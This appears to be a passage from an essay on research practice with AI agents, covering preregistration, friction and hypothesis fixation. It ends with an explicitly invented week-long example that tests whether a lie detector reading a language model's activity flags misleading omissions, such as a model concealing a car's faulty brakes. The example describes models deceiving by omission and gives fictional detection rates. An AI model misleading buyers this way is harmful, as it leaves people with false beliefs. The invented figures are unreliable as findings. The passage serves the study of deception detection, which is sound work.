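- For a company, it would compare the draft with the company's existing designs and point out where the draft looks generic.
- For the web as a whole, it would offer a menu of distinct styles beside the button that generates a site, and label each site with the style its creator chose.

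Shin and colleagues did not test these proposals. A research agent could do something similar by asking which of several meanings of "deception" the researcher has in mind. That would help with planning, and it might also reduce fixation if the options were really different.

Small studies of such friction are only mildly encouraging. In *Reflexa* (2026), people who made art with code and AI answered structured questions about their work, and reported that their changes became clearer and more deliberate. *Reviving Reflection-in-Action* (Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and Wadley, 2026) tested whether requiring people to draw would help them reflect. Nine design students used an image generator to create app mascots, giving it typed requests in one session, sketches in another, and sketches with short written tags in a third. The generator turned the sketches into deliberately rough pictures so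 that students would have to build on them.

The students drew 68 ideas of their own when they used sketches, 55 when they typed, and 54 when they used sketches with tags. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues estimated a 74% probability that sketching increased the number of ideas. The evidence on variety and quality was inconclusive, and adding tags probably made the ideas less original. The evidence that sketching reduced enjoyment was much stronger, with a probability of 99%, and the students strongly preferred typing. People who can choose their own tools may stop using one that slows them down.

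### The case against friction

Delay has drawbacks even when people tolerate it. In Gold's trial in the 1960s, people made better decisions when the computer answered quickly. If a researcher's first idea is wrong, a morning of planning may only add detail to it, when a quick test would have exposed the mistake. Most of these practices also make little sense for debugging.

People can also get round the rules by exploring freely, finding a version that works and then preregistering it as if it were new. Vaccaro's template requires researchers to disclose all earlier trials, but Vaccaro acknowledges that dishonest researchers can lie. Honest researchers also bend the rules. The plan for *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) specified five runs of an AI research system and excluded a pilot. After seeing the results of three runs, the researchers changed the plan to count the pilot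 as the first. They disclosed the change, so readers can judge it, but the written plan did not prevent it.

Some economists have questioned whether preregistration is worth the trouble when an experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. Vaccaro replies that this is when researchers need it most, because expense no longer stops them from trying versions until one works. This is a good argument about false positives, but it doesn't address the concern that a fixed plan may stop people from noticing something better.

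An experiment with 33 students illustrates that concern. They analysed a dataset whose points formed a picture of a gorilla when plotted. Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX* reports that 14 of the 19 students with specific hypotheses to test missed the gorilla, compared with 5 of the 14 without. The sample is small, but a researcher who asks an agent only for the planned statistic could make the same mistake by never looking at the data.

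Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) argue in *The data-hypothesis relationship* that people can't observe anything without some hypothesis, and that only bad hypotheses are a liability. Researchers can act on both this view and the opposing view that hypotheses are a liability by plotting some data and reading raw outputs before they write a prediction, then testing the prediction on data they haven't seen. This takes a few hours, and an agent can make the plots.

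### A week with a lie detector

The following example is invented, including the results. A researcher has trained a detector that reads a language model's internal activity and flags outright lies. The researcher wants to know whether the detector also responds when the model misleads by omission.

On Monday morning, the researcher reads 40 conversations without the agent. In one, the model is selling a used car with faulty brakes. When the buyer asks about the car's condition, the model truthfully replies that the tyres are new and leaves out the brakes. These conversations are for exploration and won't count towards the result. In the afternoon, the researcher writes a page and sends it to a colleague:

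- Question: does the detector flag misleading omissions more often than harmless ones? An omission is misleading if it leaves the buyer with a false belief about what they asked.
- Prediction: the detector will flag 40% of misleading omissions and 10% of harmless ones.
- Decision rule: a gap of at least 20 percentage points in two of three experimental designs means yes. A smaller gap in all three means no. If only one design shows a large gap, the project gets one more week.
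- Stopping rule: the project ends if the detector catches fewer than 70% of new outright lies after one attempt to repair it, because there would be no working detector to test. It also ends if the researcher and the colleague agree on fewer than 50 of 60 conversations about whether the omission is misleading, because the question would be too vague.

On Tuesday, the agent proposes a plan, and the researcher asks what the plan assumes. It assumes the model knows that the brakes matter, so they add a separate check of whether the model would expect a buyer to care about them. The agent then builds three designs. In the first, the model has instructions not to mention the brakes. In the second, it will earn a commission on the sale but has no instructions to hide anything. In the third, it reads a misleading answer that a person wrote, presented as its own earlier reply.

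Each design also includes harmless omissions, in which the buyer asks only about the size of the boot. The agent runs 400 conversations of each type in each design overnight, along with 400 new outright lies. It saves the detector's scores in a file that nobody will open until Thursday.

On Wednesday, the researcher and the colleague work without agents. They separately read 60 of the conversations, without seeing the scores, and decide whether each omission is misleading. They agree on 54, so they continue the project.

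They open the file together at two o'clock on Thursday. The detector caught 86% of the new lies, so it works on what it was trained to find.

| Design | Misleading omissions flagged | Harmless omissions flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed to hide the fault | 62% | 55% | 7 points |
| Paid a commission | 14% | 6% | 8 points |
| Answer written by a person | 9% | 5% | 4 points |

The margin of error on each gap is at most about 7 points, so all three are clearly below 20. Under the decision rule, the answer is no, and the prediction was wrong. A faster version of the project might have used only the first design and compared it with ordinary honest answers. The detector flags about 5% of those, so the gap would have been 57 points and the project would have looked like a great success.

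The detector seems to respond to instructions to hide something, whether or not the answer misleads anyone. This idea came from the same data, so testing it requires a new prediction and new conversations.

On Friday, the researcher explains the result to another colleague without notes or an agent. The colleague asks what would happen if the model were told to hide something trivial, such as the colour of the seats. The researcher writes down a prediction that the detector would flag those answers too.

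The plan delayed the first number by about three days, since the agent could have produced it by Monday evening. The original project is over, and its report will be held for two weeks before release. After that, when the surprise has worn off, the researcher will decide whether the new question deserves a project.
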